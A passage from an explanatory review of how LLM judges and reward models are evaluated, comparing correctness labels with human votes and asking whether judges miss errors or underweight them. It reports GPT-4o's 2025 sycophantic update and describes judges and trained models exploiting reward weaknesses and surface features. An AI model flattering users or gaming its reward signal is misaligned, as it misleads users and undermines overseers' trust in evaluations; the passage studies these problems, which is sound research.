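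Liu, Nguyen and colleagues also collected 145 pairs on which developers chose the program they would rather use. These are different pairs from the 660, so we can't use them to measure how often the labels conflict, but we can use them to compare judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.8% on correctness and 64.8% on preference, while Mistral Nemo, a much smaller model, scored 51.4% and 66.2%. Much like Judge T, Mistral Nemo was close to guessing on correctness but predicted developers' choices as well as a stronger model did. Its lead on preference is only two pairs, though, so despite the large gap on correctness, the results don't prove that the ranking reverses on preference.

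WebCraftBench's automated scores agreed with human votes on 168 of 197 pairs and conflicted on the other 14.7%. On the 50 pairs with the widest score gaps, the only disagreement was over the polished application that crashes. On the other 147, the scores and votes agreed 81% of the time. The score combines several components, so it isn't purely a correctness label. Six annotators had also reviewed and corrected the votes, and uncorrected votes might conflict with the scores more often.

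Other studies had experts repeat the vote, which gives an indirect measure of how often ordinary voters miss errors. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students used a search engine to fact-check the responses in 160 battles, then chose a winner for each. They agreed with the original voters 72–83% of the time and with each other five to ten percentage points more often. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of that gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

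The gap disappears in *BigCodeArena* (2025), where voters could run the code before choosing. Two experienced programmers repeated the votes from 470 sessions and agreed with the original voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. The average, 83.2%, equals the programmers' agreement with each other. Seeing what the code does may have helped voters catch errors they would miss by reading, but voters on a coding site may also know more about the subject than typical Arena visitors.

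*Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) reports the highest conflict rate. In one experiment, 80 participants each made five choices between a false response and a true but uninformative one, and they preferred the false response in 273 of 400 choices (68%). Whether those 273 choices count as conflicts depends on the objective check. A check for false statements favours the uninformative response, but an answer key would probably reject both, since one gives a wrong answer and the other gives none.

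The participants then had to verify a sentence from the response they had chosen. Of those who had preferred the falsehood, 85% got this right, compared with 92% of those who had preferred the truth. So an inability to check facts doesn't seem to explain most of the choices. But participants checked the sentence only after choosing, so they may not have noticed the falsehood when they chose.

Arena has by far the largest collection with both labels. In July 2026, it added a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. Its system extracts the claims in each response that someone could check on the web, estimates the probability that each is true, and compares the average probability for the two responses. Arena labelled about 130,000 text battles this way, and 76% of them contained at least one checkable claim.

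Arena reports a weak positive correlation between models' factuality scores and their preference scores, and calls the two largely orthogonal. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as factuality gets more weight. The announcement gives no figure for how often the more factual response lost the vote, and readers can't infer it from a weak correlation across models.

Such a figure would also include votes that were not mistakes. Arena's method never penalises a response for making no claims, and it ranks a short response that is entirely true above a long one that is 90% true. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) argues that people would prefer the short one only when the stakes are extremely high. A voter who chooses the longer response may have noticed its errors and still found it more useful.

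A stricter rule would count a response as correct only if it contained no false claims. In Arena's data, text responses averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors fell at random, a response with five claims would have about a 50% chance of being entirely true (0.87⁵). About half of the pairs of such responses would then have exactly one correct response, a quarter would have two, and a quarter would have none. Real errors probably cluster in certain responses, which would change these shares. Still, the definition of a correct response can affect how many pairs could have conflicting labels.

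If the same people mark errors and choose winners, which is simpler, the two judgements influence each other. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) showed annotators some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These should have lost marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy or fluency. Annotators struggled to keep the criteria separate, and the paper suggests that someone who dislikes a response may also assume that it contains more errors. A dataset that takes both labels from the same people would therefore understate the conflict between correctness and preference. Even so, factual errors lowered the annotators' overall scores much less than some other faults did.

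### Are votes easier to predict in maths?

If voters can recognise the correct answer in some subjects but not in others, a good reward model should predict their choices best in the subjects where they can. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) report results in *DualEval* that partly fit this prediction. They tested two reward models on Arena votes in four domains, leaving out ties. One is Arena's private model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human preferences. The other is the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

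| Domain | Pairs | Private reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Both models did best on maths. The private model scored 13 to 16 points higher on maths than on other expert subjects, which is more than sampling error is likely to explain, even with only 120 maths pairs. The public model scored five points higher, which could easily be chance.

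Coding fits less well. Programs also have right and wrong answers, yet the private model predicted coding votes no better than votes on everyday requests, and the public model did worst on coding. Voters may find it harder to check a program by reading it than to check a final number. The reward models may also be bad at finding bugs. JudgeBench suggests this, because the reward models it tested scored near chance on code pairs. The table can't separate these explanations, because the pairs have no correctness labels.

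Factors other than correctness could also explain the maths result. The maths pairs may have come from models further apart in quality, or voters may agree more about maths, which would raise the label ceiling. The voters may also differ, since the everyday prompts came from a general set of Arena conversations and the other three domains from a set of expert conversations. Leaving out ties could also matter, because if voters often call two correct solutions a tie, the remaining maths pairs will more often have exactly one correct response. The advantage may be smaller for other judges, as it was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on PPE's votes.

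Another result from the same study counts against the idea that maths votes follow correctness especially closely. Li, Huang and colleagues ranked 18 language models by their answers to benchmark questions and compared the rankings with Arena's public vote-based leaderboards. The correlation was 0.76 for coding, 0.70 for other expert subjects and 0.68 for maths. If maths votes depended more on correctness, the maths correlation should have been the highest. With only 18 models, differences this small may be due to chance, and the maths benchmarks consist largely of competition problems, which may differ from the questions Arena visitors ask.

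## Does a judge miss the error, or see it and give it little weight?

A judge that picks the wrong response in a correctness pair may have missed the error, or it may have seen the error and picked that response anyway because it was fuller, clearer or better laid out. "Seeing" an error means only that the judge can say which answer is correct when asked. The accuracy score is the same in both cases, but the fixes are different. A judge that misses errors needs more ability or more room to reason, while a judge that sees errors but gives them little weight needs different instructions or training labels.

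### What each explanation predicts

Suppose two judges both score 40% on correctness pairs in which the wrong answer is longer and better formatted. Judge M (for missing) finds the error in 40% of pairs and chooses by style in the rest. Judge W (for weighting) finds the error in every pair but gives style more weight in 60% of them.

| Pairs | Judge M | Judge W |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer has the better style | 40% | 40% |
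| Both answers have the same style | 70% | 100% |
| Correct answer has the better style | 100% | 100% |

When the two responses match in style, M finds the error in 40% of pairs and guesses on the rest, so it picks the correct response 70% of the time. W sees every error and has no style difference to weigh against it, so it is always right. Having the judge write out a solution before its verdict would help only M, and telling it to put correctness first would help only W.

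A judge can score below 50% without ever letting style outweigh an error it found. M scores 40% this way, because it goes by style only when it has nothing else to go on. A judge's score when the styles match gives a rough test. If that score is a, the judge found the error in about 2a − 1 of the pairs. When the wrong answer looks better, missed errors alone can't take its score below 2a − 1, so a lower score suggests that it found some errors but let style outweigh them.

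### Judging compared with solving

If judges fail because they can't work out which answer is right, models that are better at answering the questions should also be better at judging the answers. Tan and colleagues checked this by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves.

| Model | All, solving / judging | Maths, solving / judging | Coding, solving / judging |
|---|---|---|---|
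| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64.6% / 64.3% | 60.7% / 66.1% | 88.1% / 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% / 56.9% | 67.9% / 69.6% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% / 56.6% | 58.9% / 75.0% | 73.8% / 59.5% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 40.3% / 47.1% | 37.5% / 64.3% | 64.3% / 26.2% |

The published table lists Llama as solving 63.3% of the maths questions and 67.9% of the reasoning questions, but the two figures seem to be swapped. No whole number of correct answers out of 56 maths questions gives 63.3%, and switching the figures reproduces the published total.

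The four models rank in the same order at solving and judging, and for three of them the two totals are within two points of each other. A judge could produce this match by solving the problem and picking the response that agrees with its own answer. It would judge exactly as well as it solved if its wrong answers always agreed with the wrong response, and better if they agreed with neither, because it would then have to guess. If GPT-4o flipped a coin for each verdict on the questions it couldn't solve, it would score about 66% under JudgeBench's two-order rule. It scored about nine points less, perhaps because it wrote both responses and tends to repeat the same mistakes.

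Four models is a small sample, and GPT-4o's solving score partly depends on how Tan and colleagues chose the questions, since they kept only those it got right some of the time. There are also two exceptions, which partly cancel out in the totals.

In maths, all four models were better at judging answers than at solving the problems. The advantage ranged from one pair out of 56 for Llama to 15 for Gemini. Seeing two candidate answers probably helps, because a model can check a solution it wouldn't have found itself. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to identify.

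In coding, all four models were worse at judging solutions than at solving the problems. Claude solved 37 of the 42 problems but picked the correct program in only 27 pairs, so inability to solve the problem can't explain most of its errors. Two correct programs can look different, which makes it hard to check one against the other, and finding a bug may mean tracing someone else's code on unusual inputs. Failing at this is still a lack of ability, but a different ability from writing the program. Some of the coding gap also comes from the two-order rule, under which random guessing would score about the same as Gemini's 26.2%.

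The same model wrote both responses in each JudgeBench pair, so they are similar in style, and style can't explain much of the judges' low scores. Most of those low scores probably reflect errors the judges missed.

### Making the judge write its own answer first

Changing the prompt is another way to test whether a judge is unable to see the error. Frick and colleagues gave the LLM judges in PPE two prompts. With the one from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the judge only has to pick the better response. With the one from Arena-Hard, it has to answer the user's question itself, then analyse both responses, and then give a verdict.

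With the longer prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean score on correctness pairs rose from 59% to 68%, but its preference accuracy rose only from 65.3% to 67.3%. If the judge had already identified the right answer but given correctness little weight, working out the answer again would not have raised its score. The nine-point rise therefore suggests that, with the short prompt, Claude often failed to identify the correct response.

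The small gain on preference is about what the earlier formula for preference accuracy predicts. With the shares from the example of Judges C and T, a nine-point improvement in finding the correct response raises preference accuracy by only 1.6 points. Those shares are invented, so the close match with the observed two-point gain is partly luck. Even so, the small gain isn't evidence that the extra work failed.

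GPT-4o's JudgeBench score also rose, by nearly six points, when it wrote its own answer first. In Tan and colleagues' results, it gained about six points on knowledge and reasoning and nine on maths, but got one fewer coding pair right. Writing its own answer seems to help a judge most when it can compare final results. Zhang and colleagues trained Mix-GRM to use depth reasoning, which also begins by solving the user's problem, and this helped most on correctness pairs.

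However, the prompts differ in more than one way. The longer one asks for an analysis as well as an answer, and asking for a reference answer may also hint that correctness matters. Some of Claude's nine points could therefore come from giving correctness more weight. Testing a third prompt that asks for the analysis but not the judge's own answer would help show how many.

### The same error in three styles

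Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, varied style while keeping the right and wrong answers fixed. They built the pairs in three steps.

1. For each prompt, they obtained one good response and one bad one. For chat, they got GPT-4o to insert a factual error into its own correct response, and people checked that it had. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and took one response that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, the label depends on whether the model should have refused.
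2. They had GPT-4o remove the markdown formatting from each response to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one.
3. They compared each of the three good versions with each of the three bad ones, which gives nine comparisons per prompt.

The finished set has 1,327 prompts with nine comparisons each, or 11,943 in total. In three of the nine, the two responses match in style. In another three, the good response is more elaborate, and in the last three, the bad response is. Hard accuracy is the average accuracy over these last three.

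Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models of 2024, had a hard accuracy of 46.6%, which Liu and colleagues stress is below the 50% that random guessing would get. But its 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 70.1% over all nine comparisons. A model that looked only at style would average 50%, because each style mismatch appears in both directions, so the reward model did detect many errors.

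Those two figures don't show that Skywork-Reward saw any errors and gave them little weight. Judge M, which misses errors but never discounts one it sees, would average 70% over the nine comparisons and have a hard accuracy of 40%, lower than Skywork-Reward's. A mixture of missed errors and style used as a tie-breaker could explain the whole result.

A newer Skywork reward model gives slightly better evidence of overruling. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it scored 87.3% on RM-Bench when the styles matched and 70.6% when the worse answer was more elaborate. By the rough test above, missed errors alone shouldn't lower its score below 74.6%. It scored four points below that, which suggests that it sometimes overruled an error, unless errors are also harder to find in longer responses. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by less than two points, so style explains few of its remaining errors.

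A reward model's scores can't show whether the model barely detected an error or detected it and gave it almost no weight, as an example from Liu and colleagues illustrates. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised it by 0.19, to 4.66.

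The style gap also varies widely by subject. When a concise good response is paired with a formatted bad one, the bad one is about 12 times as long in chat (489 tokens against 40), 2.3 times as long in maths and 1.3 times as long in code. Summarising a response also removes content as well as formatting, so a judge that prefers 489 tokens with one mistake to 40 tokens with none may be giving credit for the extra information. In that case it is weighing the mistake against the information, and layout has little to do with its choice.

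### Asking judges about 87 qualities

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish what a judge perceives from what it values. They ran 21 judges, with between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public sources, including JudgeBench, RM-Bench, PPE and Arena votes. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and, in separate calls, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, verbosity and final-answer correctness.

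Each attribute question was asked with the two responses in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million calls. The main analysis keeps an attribute judgement only if the judge named the same response both times. It also leaves out the two smallest judges, which chose the response shown second about 80% of the time.

When two of the remaining 19 judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one pair about home workouts, eight judges preferred response A and 11 preferred B. All 19 said B was more specific, and all 18 with a stable view said A was more insightful. The judges seem to have differed over whether specificity or insight mattered more.

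A small study with seven human raters found something similar. On 21 cases on which the models had disagreed, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. But Cao and colleagues chose those cases because the differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes in each.

The high averages depend heavily on attributes that a judge can identify from the text alone. Agreement about correctness is much lower, as these figures for all 21 judges show.

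| Attribute | Agreement when winners match | Agreement when winners differ |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Organization | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Instruction adherence | 90.9% | 74.6% |
| Logical validity | 89.6% | 67.7% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

When two judges choose different winners, they nearly always agree on which response is longer, but about a third of the time they disagree on which has the correct final answer. Their agreement about correctness is 26 points lower than when they choose the same winner. This fits with one of them having missed the error, because if judges usually saw the error and gave it little weight, their agreement about correctness should stay high even when their verdicts differ.

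The judges' verdicts also don't suggest that they care little about correctness. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each judge's verdicts,

P(judge picks A) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))]

where d for an attribute is +1 if the judge said A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if it had no stable view. Each weight w measures how strongly that attribute predicts the judge's verdict, and b allows for a general lean towards A or B. Averaged over the judges, final-answer correctness had the second-largest weight of the 87, after harmfulness, at about four times the average size.

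These results have weaknesses. A judge that already likes a response may also report that its answer is correct, as people seem to do, so the disagreement over correctness could result from the disagreement over the winner. Also, both judges gave a stable view on final-answer correctness in only 9.9% of the pairs where their verdicts differed, partly because many requests have no final answer.

The 85.9% figure has the same problem. It covers only 22% of the possible comparisons, and it falls to 69.5% if the analysis uses one order instead of two. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear difference" as a separate answer and corrected for chance, the judges agreed less on attributes than on winners.

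Differences in weighting seem to explain some disagreements. When two judges both had stable views on at least 20 of the same attributes, and those views all matched, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. But the rate fell to 7.5% with at least 40 such attributes, so qualities on which they had no stable view may explain some of these disagreements.

Some judges' weights also match their mistakes. When Cao and colleagues refitted the model using the majority view of the attributes for every judge, Mistral-Small-24B's largest positive weight was on formatting. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the formatting, Mistral-Small-24B scored 29.7%, the lowest of the 21 judges.

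### What happens when researchers change the weights

If a judge detects errors but weights them badly, better weights should fix its verdicts even if its judgements of each attribute stay the same. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing each judge's overall verdict with a weighted sum of its attribute judgements. They fitted the weights separately for each judge and dataset, using the labels on 75% of the dataset, and tested them on the other 25%.

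Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and every judge improved on average. The results were much less consistent across individual datasets. The test sets in the table contain 154 JudgeBench pairs, 286 RM-Bench pairs and 449 pairs from Arena-Expert, a set of human votes on expert-level prompts.

| Judge | JudgeBench, before → after | RM-Bench, before → after | Arena-Expert, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
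| Kimi-K3 | 93.5% → 80.5% | 83.6% → 99.7% | 59.0% → 62.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2% → 84.4% | 83.6% → 99.0% | 61.2% → 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.2% → 66.2% | 64.7% → 97.2% | 59.2% → 57.2% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.7% → 63.6% | 29.7% → 94.1% | 55.7% → 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.6% → 66.9% | 52.8% → 92.0% | 47.2% → 58.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.1% → 50.6% | 35.3% → 71.0% | 48.8% → 51.2% |
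| Average of all 21 | 73.2% → 70.9% | 65.1% → 94.4% | 59.6% → 60.2% |

Kimi-K3, the largest judge, lost 20 correct verdicts on JudgeBench and gained 46 on RM-Bench. The evidence that Kimi weighs correctness properly on JudgeBench is stronger than the evidence that it gives style too much weight on RM-Bench.

On JudgeBench, Kimi's verdict evidently used information that its attribute answers didn't contain. Kimi may have worked through the problem, and a weighted sum of answers about attributes such as clarity and rigour can't do that. JudgeBench also had the lowest share of stable attribute views when winners differed, and only 463 training pairs to fit 87 weights. So the fall doesn't mean the old weights were perfect, but it gives no sign that bad weighting caused Kimi's few errors.

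The rise on RM-Bench is much weaker evidence about Kimi than it seems. Cao and colleagues used only one of the nine style pairings, in which the correct answer is always concise and the wrong one always long and formatted. The longer response was correct just 3.8% of the time, so a rule that always picked the shorter one would score about 96%. The new weights could reach 99.7% by penalising length and formatting, whether or not Kimi had noticed any errors. Even Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scores near chance on most other datasets, rose to 71.0%. Cao and colleagues point out that the other style pairings need their own test. Weights that penalise formatting would probably do badly when the correct answer is formatted.

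Kimi's scores before reweighting are more informative. It picked the correct response in 93.5% of JudgeBench pairs, where the styles are similar, but in only 83.6% of RM-Bench pairs, where the wrong answer looks better. This gap is consistent with Kimi sometimes seeing an error but giving more weight to style. It could also arise because the benchmarks use different questions, and because RM-Bench includes safety prompts whose labels depend on when a model should refuse.

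DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B's verdicts on JudgeBench were no better than guesses, but its reweighted attribute judgements scored 66.9%. So a judge's attribute answers can contain information about correctness even when its verdicts don't reflect it. Better weighting is only one possible reason for the higher score. The attribute method also uses 174 calls per pair instead of one and cancels some position bias, and verdicts that couldn't be parsed counted as errors.

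New weights barely helped on Arena-Expert. The average gain was 0.6 points, and Kimi's gain of 15 votes out of 449 could be chance. Voters may want things too different, or vote too inconsistently, for any one set of weights to predict their votes well.

No single set of weights would suit every dataset. Picking the response a judge called more verbose matched the label 79% of the time on Nectar, a preference dataset labelled by an AI model, but 27% on PPE's correctness pairs.

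The study also compared reweighting with fine-tuning on four of the models. Reweighting did better on all four with 256 labels per dataset, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with all the training labels. Fine-tuning may have changed what those three judges could detect, or it may have learned combinations of attributes that a simple sum can't express.

The other comparison gave the judge a rubric, a written list of the six attributes that mattered most for the dataset. The rubric raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%, even though the judge's fitted weights moved slightly further from the ones that best matched the labels. Telling a judge what to value may therefore change more than its weights.

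### Correct verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also miss the error and still pick the correct response, perhaps because that response is longer. This still counts as a success when accuracy is measured. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested for it by training a judge to list the differences between two responses, mark each as material or immaterial, turn the material ones into criteria, and only then choose a winner. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

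They first trained the judge to imitate about 50,000 worked examples written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder pairs. The reward was

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × (match score / number of reference reasons)

where another language model compares the judge's reasons with a reference list and gives each match between 0 and 1. If the list has four reasons and the judge fully matches two and half-matches another, a correct verdict earns 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. A wrong verdict earns nothing however good the reasons are.

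To see what the reasons added, Chen and colleagues trained another version with a reward for the verdict alone. They tested both versions on RewardBench, RM-Bench, and pairs from HelpSteer3. For the HelpSteer3 pairs, a language model had written reference reasons based on the human annotators' agreement. They also measured "spurious correctness", meaning correct verdicts that don't rest on the reference reasons.

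| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Reference reasons found, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for the verdict | 85.4% | 71.8% | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdict and reasons | 86.1% | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict raised accuracy slightly on HelpSteer3 and doubled spurious correctness. It also raised the score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where style doesn't help on average. These changes suggest that the judge learned to rely more on surface features. A developer who saw only the RewardBench or HelpSteer3 accuracy would have thought the judge had improved.

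Chen and colleagues test whether a correct verdict comes with the right reasons, but their test has limits. The version with the lowest spurious correctness was trained with a reward for matching reasons of this kind, and language models both wrote the reference reasons and helped score the matches during training. The reason a judge lists may also not be what produced its verdict. A researcher could check this by correcting the error the judge cited and seeing whether the verdict changes. Chen and colleagues also decided in advance that style usually doesn't matter, so their method trains the judge in what to value as well as what to look for.

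### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies fully distinguishes whether a particular judge misses an error or sees it and gives it little weight, but a researcher could combine their methods to test this. The experiment would use a few hundred correctness pairs, each in RM-Bench's three styles, and give the judge three requests in separate conversations.

1. Which response is better overall?
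2. Which response is correct, ignoring everything else?
3. Here is a reference solution. Which response is better overall?

The pairs to look at are those on which the judge got the first question wrong.

| On those pairs | If it missed the error | If it gave the error little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is correct? | At or below chance | Usually right |
| Verdict with the reference solution | Usually changes to the correct response | Usually stays the same |

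The answers to the second question need a correction for lucky guesses. Suppose the judge chose the wrong response overall in 100 pairs, but named the correct one in 60 of them when asked only about correctness. If it knew the answer in k pairs and guessed in the rest, then k + (100 − k)/2 = 60, so k is 20. The judge would have seen the error but given it too little weight in about 20 pairs, and missed it in most of the other 80. Cao and colleagues have both overall verdicts and answers about final-answer correctness for the same JudgeBench pairs, so they could make a first estimate without running more models.

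The third request is flawed because showing a judge the solution may also make it give correctness more weight. Cao and colleagues propose a check that would help, which is to ask the attribute questions under both the original and the changed prompt and count how many answers flip. If the judge's answers about correctness change while those about clarity and detail stay the same, the reference solution has probably supplied information the judge lacked. If none of the answers change but the verdict does, the prompt has probably changed how much weight the judge gives each attribute.

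A reward model can't answer questions, but its design allows a more direct version of the experiment. Its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal features. A researcher could freeze the rest of the network, retrain that layer on correctness pairs with matched styles, and test it on new pairs in all nine style combinations. A large improvement would mean that the features already contained the information and the old weights used it poorly. If accuracy hardly changed, the reward model was probably missing the errors.

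## Which test predicts how a reward model performs in use

Which test predicts better depends on the outcome a developer cares about, such as people preferring a chatbot's responses or a maths tutor giving more correct answers. In PPE's training experiment, accuracy on preference pairs best predicted later votes, though accuracy on maths correctness pairs came close. Scores on RewardBench 2, whose labels mostly concern correctness, predict best-of-N results well, and most of those results are rates of correct answers. Reinforcement learning results are harder to predict from either kind of score, because they also depend on how well the reward model suits the language model being trained.

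### PPE's training experiment

Frick and colleagues trained the same language model with nine different reward models and let people vote on the results.

1. They collected 8,000 prompts: 7,000 from the pool of Chatbot Arena conversations that also supplied PPE's preference pairs, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from the MATH training set.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each prompt, or 128,000 in all.
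3. Each reward model scored every response. The top-scoring response to a prompt became the "chosen" one, and a random draw from the ranking supplied the "rejected" one. The draw landed on the same rank for all nine reward models.
4. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one on each reward model's choices.
5. Over six days in September 2024, Arena visitors compared the nine copies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes.

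Only the reward model differed between the nine copies, so differences in their vote scores come from the reward models or from chance. The table lists those scores next to each reward model's accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs.

| Reward model | Arena score of the trained Llama | Correctness, mean | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 69% | 79% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 62% | 71% |
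| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 60% | 73% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 64% | 68% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 61% | 71% |
| None (original Llama) | 1178 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 61% | 70% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56% | 63% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 63% | 70% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 61% | 65% |

On the Arena scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the best copy, which scored 44 points above the worst, would beat it about 56% of the time. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Four of the nine reward models produced a Llama that scored below the original, but by less than that margin. Size predicted performance poorly too, since the largest reward model came last.

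Accuracy on preference pairs had the highest correlation with these scores, at 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models in PPE's preference data had almost no correlation with the scores. Among the correctness subjects, maths had the highest correlation, at about 0.75, followed by general knowledge at about 0.49 and code at about 0.41. Science and instruction following were each below 0.2. Mean accuracy across all five subjects had a correlation of about 0.60. The correlations for correctness are calculated from the published accuracies, which are rounded to whole points.

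A reward model's score in its weakest category predicted the votes better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues put the scores for categories such as coding, maths and hard prompts on a common scale and varied how much the lowest ones counted. The correlation for preference accuracy peaked at 0.80 when the lowest scores counted most. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it.

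They also repeated the analysis with vote scores corrected for length and formatting. The correlations for preference pairs fell slightly, but those for correctness pairs did not change. So preference pairs were probably predictive in small part because voters in the test and voters in the experiment liked the same styles.

### How much nine reward models can show

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The interval for maths is almost the same, so we can't tell from this experiment whether preference pairs or maths pairs predict votes better. Removing one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, also lowers the correlation for maths from 0.75 to 0.61 and the one for mean correctness from 0.60 to 0.33.

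The best correlation in a long list is also likely to be too high. PPE has 12 metrics and 12 domains, and Frick and colleagues looked for the best predictors after they had the nine results. A fair test would try the winning metric on new reward models.

The choice of reward models may have had the opposite effect. Frick and colleagues picked popular ones with high RewardBench scores because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Among these models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with fewer votes. The experiment included no models with low RewardBench scores, so this result doesn't show that RewardBench would rank bad reward models above good ones.

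The training method also limits how far the result generalizes. Each reward model only ranked 16 responses to each prompt, and DPO used that ranking without the size of the gaps between scores. All the responses came from the original Llama, so the reward models never scored text from a model already changed by training. This makes the experiment more like best-of-N than reinforcement learning, and Frick and colleagues warn that other algorithms may require different qualities in a reward model.

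The experiment's only outcome was votes from Arena visitors, who also supplied the preference labels. No one reported whether the nine copies of Llama gave more correct answers than before, so the experiment can't show that a reward model that scores well on correctness pairs leads to more correct answers, or that one that scores well on preference pairs doesn't.

Votes can also be the wrong outcome to aim for. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the usual tests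 looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small trial seemed to like it. A better prediction of user approval would therefore not have helped.

### Picking the best of N responses

Best-of-N, like a pairwise test, depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N. As this suggests, accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts the results of training.

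Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that has not been through RLHF. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering maths, code, general reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest, and the researchers graded that response as if it were the language model's only answer. Across the reward models, the average benchmark result had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

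Individual subsets also predicted results in related subjects. Scores on the maths subset strongly predicted results in maths and coding. Factuality scores correlated most strongly with the overall result, perhaps because spotting a false statement helps with many kinds of question. The subset that tests whether a response answers the right prompt had a lower correlation, but none of the seven benchmarks measures that skill directly.

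This is the best evidence that tests of correctness predict later correctness. But the correlation of 0.87 is not comparable with PPE's 0.77, because the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and one language model wrote all the responses. Only the chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, measures preference, and an LLM judges the responses, so the result provides little evidence about human votes.

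A larger N doesn't always help. PPE's correctness set has 32 responses per prompt, so Frick and colleagues could plot how often the reward model's top pick was correct as N rose from 1 to 32. On the programming questions, many reward models chose correct programs less often beyond a certain N. A larger set of responses is more likely to include a correct program, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model overrates.

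RM-Bench, which compares right and wrong answers in several styles, has a more mixed record. Liu and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with the performance of language models after reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared nine reward models' RM-Bench scores with their best-of-16 performance. They found a strong negative correlation on safety prompts, where reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench tended to pick worse responses. The researchers say the safety results were unstable because they relied on GPT-4o-mini to decide whether each response was a refusal. Given that instability and the small number of reward models, the negative correlation is a reason to be cautious about RM-Bench's safety scores but not to ignore them.

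### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. Again they started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO averaged 60.3.

Low scores on RewardBench 2 roughly identified the worst reward models, but differences among higher scores predicted little about results in training. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models about as good as the DPO version.

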